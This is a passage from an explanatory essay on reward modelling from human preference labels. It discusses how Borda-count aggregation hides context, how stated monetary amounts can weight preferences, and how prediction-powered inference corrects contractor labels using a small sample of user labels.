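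Their first theorem is about the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate does well by beating many others. For a response $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses,

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. This is the average share of comparisons that $a$ wins. Given unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, standard training ranks the responses exactly by their Borda counts. Real training has limited data and an uneven choice of pairs, so it only approximates this.

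The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two responses, but with more, the ranking of A and B can depend on what else is in the set. For example, a third response, C, might give the same advice as B but ramble, making it worse than B by 0.5 for everyone. If tenants label all three pairs equally often after the outcome, A beats each of B and C 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for A. Adding C changes the best-fitting difference between A and B from +0.41 to about −0.3.

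That is the right order, but C contains no information about how much anyone could lose. If the third response had been a slightly worse copy of A, A would have won 80 per cent of its comparisons on average and B only 40 per cent. In practice, the other responses are usually whatever the assistant happened to write.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where hidden context doesn't distort the ranking. A response's value to a particular person can differ from its average value. If these differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, preference learning generally ranks responses by their average value. The tenant's responses don't meet this condition, because A's value changes by 5 relative to B's depending on the lease.

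In general, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. If tenants without a break clause lost only 1 from A instead of 4, A's average gain would be +0.2, so A would be the better response. But 60 per cent of labels collected after the outcome would favour A in both cases, so any method that ranks the responses correctly in one case from these labels would rank them incorrectly in the other.

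The paper's example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

Giving people with strong preferences more weight would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The existing rule, Borda count, can also be manipulated. Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, so users who know their choices train an assistant may have a reason to do the same.

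Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose detecting hidden context by having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's crowdworker data, which combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, with nothing in the reward model's input to distinguish the two. On a measure where 1 means hidden context explains none of the variation, one version of the method scored 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together.

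They then tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. For a model that penalized responses with a wide range of scores, the figure was 13.4 per cent, with accuracy on helpfulness only 2 points lower. A similar penalty might count against response A, if comparisons with enough other responses showed how widely its value varied. But the range comes from comparisons too, so the developer couldn't use it to find out whether the unlucky tenants lost 4 or 400.

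### Recording amounts as well as choices

The obvious remedy is to ask people how much better the preferred response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking for an amount of money. A labeler reads two responses and states what she would be willing to pay to get one instead of the other. The reward model then learns scores that minimize

$$\sum_i \left(r(A_i) - r(B_i) - w_i\right)^2$$

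where $w_i$ is the stated amount, negative if the labeler prefers B. For a single pair, the best difference in scores is the average amount. If tenants reported +1 or −4 after the outcome, the result would be −1.0, which has both the right sign and the right size.

They also prove that no training method can always find the model a single person prefers using only that person's comparison labels. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another on a question about style. Two people could agree about which response is better in each case and still prefer different models, because they care about the two questions to different degrees. Their labels would be the same, so no method that used only those labels could choose the right model for both.

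To test their proposal, Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers give amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing. The amounts seem sensible in the two examples the paper shows. One labeler gave 6.34 for a full answer about data structures over a bare error message, and one gave 0.13 for a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family".

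In one experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on only three requests. For each request they gave a choice and an amount, and afterwards they said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 such cases, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on choices. Most of the difference came from 48 cases where the two methods disagreed.

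In a fuller test, Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot by each method and checked how often it favoured the preferred response in new pairs. The rates were almost the same, at 51.6 per cent with amounts and 51.1 with choices. Weighting pairs by the stated amounts gave 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. Training on amounts did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6 against 66.7 per cent), which is roughly the intended tradeoff.

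These results support using amounts to balance one person's priorities, but they don't show how to add up amounts from different people. Whitfill and Slocum explicitly set that problem aside by treating the goal as the developer's own preference. A wealthy tenant might pay $2,000 to avoid a mistake that would annoy her, while a poor tenant could offer only $200 to avoid one that would leave her unable to buy food. Adding up the dollars would give the wealthy tenant ten times the weight.

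Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between labelers by dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. This is reasonable when all the labelers see a similar mix of requests, but it would work badly for users who label answers to their own requests. If one user asks only about recipes and another only about housing, the adjustment makes a typical difference between recipes count as much as a typical difference between answers about housing.

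The amounts in the study were also hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more than they really would. And what a contractor would pay for a better answer to the tenant's question is different from what that answer is worth to her.

Stating amounts does not correct a mistaken forecast either. Suppose the 80 per cent of tenants who pick A when they read the responses state +1, and the other 20 per cent state −4. The average is 0, so the reward model would score the two responses equally. This is closer to the truth than +1.39, but the developer would still have no reason to prefer B.

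### Correcting contractors with a small sample of users

A developer who can't afford many labels from users can use a few to measure the contractors' error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few trusted measurements. Contractors' labels can serve as the predictions, and users' labels as the measurements.

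Suppose a developer wants to know how often users prefer the longer of two responses. Contractors prefer it in 62 per cent of 10,000 pairs. Contractors and users both label another 400 pairs, in which contractors prefer the longer response 61 per cent of the time and users 52 per cent. The contractors overstate users' preference by 9 points, so the developer subtracts 9 from 62 and estimates 53 per cent for users.

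With $f$ for a contractor's label and $y$ for a user's (1 for the longer response, 0 for the shorter), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)$$

where $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 400. On average it gives the users' true share however bad the contractors are, provided that both sets of pairs come from the same population. That condition is easy to break. If the 400 pairs come from users who enjoy giving feedback, or mostly concern easy questions, the correction may be wrong for everyone else.

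The precision depends on how often contractors and users disagree about the same pair. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact variance for yes-or-no labels. If $d$ is the rate of disagreement, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - 0.09^2}{400} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000}}$$

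This standard error is about 3.0 points if the contractors and users disagree on 35 per cent of pairs, and 1.9 points if they disagree on 15 per cent. The 400 user labels alone have a standard error of 2.5 points. If the disagreement rate is above about 25 per cent, the developer would therefore do better to discard all 10,000 contractor labels and report the 52 per cent from the user labels. For comparison, InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another 27 per cent of the time.

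Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this problem by giving the contractors' labels a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\left(\bar f_{N} - \bar f_{n}\right)$$

$\bar y$ is the users' average, and the bracket is the difference between the contractors' averages on the large and small sets, 62 minus 61. A weight of 0 removes the contractors' labels from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The best weight is larger when the contractors' labels rise and fall with the users'.

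| Disagreement | Standard error, full correction | Best weight | Weighted estimate | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.0 points | 0.30 | 52.3% | 2.4 points |
| 15% | 1.9 points | 0.70 | 52.7% | 1.8 points |

Even when disagreement is common, the contractors now help slightly.

Epidemiologists have an older method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, but it does much worse here. It uses the 400 pairs to estimate how often contractors recognize each kind of preference. In the 35 per cent case, they pick the longer response for 75 per cent of the users who prefer it, and the shorter response for 54 per cent of the users who prefer that. Solving for the share of users who prefer the longer response gives about 55 per cent, with a standard error of about 8 points. The method divides by a number that is small when contractors are barely better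 than guessing, which magnifies every error in the estimates. Chen and colleagues prove that the method has a higher variance in large samples than the full correction. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, the best-weighted version of the correction is as precise as any method can be in large samples without further assumptions.

The correction could change the reward considerably. If a pair differed only in length, the contractors' 62 per cent would give the longer response a score advantage of 0.49, while the corrected 53 per cent would give it 0.12. With a standard error of 3 points on the corrected figure, the developer couldn't be confident that users prefer longer responses.

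A developer can apply the same idea during training. The reward model's loss measures how badly its scores fit the labels. The developer takes the loss on the contractors' 10,000 labels, adds the loss on the users' 400, and subtracts the loss on the contractors' labels for the same 400 pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this works for logistic regression, which covers a Bradley-Terry model that scores responses by a few measured features such as length. A full reward model is a neural network with far more parameters than 400 labels can correct, so their guarantees don't apply.

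### When contractors' labels add information

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many trusted labels cheap ones can replace. The paper studies machine translation, where automatic scores are cheap and human scores are expensive. When cheap labels are plentiful, they reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the two kinds.

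In the example, the correlation is 0.30 when contractors and users disagree on 35 per cent of pairs and 0.71 when they disagree on 15 per cent. The squares are 0.09 and 0.50, so 10,000 contractor labels reduce the number of user labels the developer needs by about 9 per cent in the first case and about half in the second. With the contractor labels, 400 user labels are as precise as about 440 user labels alone in the first case and about 780 in the second.

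Squaring removes the sign, so contractors who reliably picked the opposite of what users wanted would be as useful as contractors who reliably agreed with them. The correction removes the 9-point gap between the averages, so the gap doesn't reduce the saving. The saving depends on whether the contractors' choices vary with the users' from pair to pair.

The correlation has to come from the pairs that users have labelled, and a small sample can give a badly wrong value. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that the weighted method can then be worse than ignoring the cheap labels. For normally distributed data and unlimited cheap labels, it helps only if the correlation exceeds

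$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With 400 user labels, the threshold is 0.05, which contractors would probably pass. With 20, it is 0.24, and a developer who wants separate corrections for housing, medical and coding questions may have only about that many for some of them. These thresholds are only a guide because comparison labels aren't normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the standard error tends to make the estimate look more precise than it is.

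The correlation is zero on the tenant's question because every tenant in the example sends the same words, so a contractor's choice can't vary with the tenant's preference. Even thousands of contractors' labels would add nothing to a developer's estimate of how many of these tenants prefer A. Labels from contractors help when they can tell from the text which response the user would want, such as when one response is muddled or answers a different question.

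### What the correction treats as the truth

The method moves the estimate toward whichever labels the developer chooses to trust. If those are users' labels, it counts every difference from them as an error, even when the difference benefits users.

Contractors who weighed the stakes picked A 10 per cent of the time, while tenants picked it 80 per cent of the time on reading. The full correction adds this 70-point gap to the contractors' share, raising it to 80 per cent and changing the difference in scores from −2.20 to +1.39. But the contractors were right about what was good for tenants, and the correction removes their judgment. Choosing an AI judge by its agreement with users' labels has the same effect. With labels given after the outcome, the corrected share is 60 per cent, so A still scores higher.

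The method can estimate the average of any quantity, so the trusted measure can be an outcome instead of a choice. Suppose the developer gives some tenants A and others B, follows 100 tenants in each group, and records how each one fared in a common unit, such as money gained or lost. If everyone who gets B ends up at 0, and those who get A end up at +1 or −4 as before, the estimated average for A would be about 1.0 lower than for B, with a standard error of 0.24. This would show that A is worse on average, which no number of comparisons could show.

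Besides the delay, the losses are hard to measure in a common unit when they aren't all financial. One tenant may owe four months' rent, while another, who followed B and stayed, may have spent those months in a flat that made her miserable.
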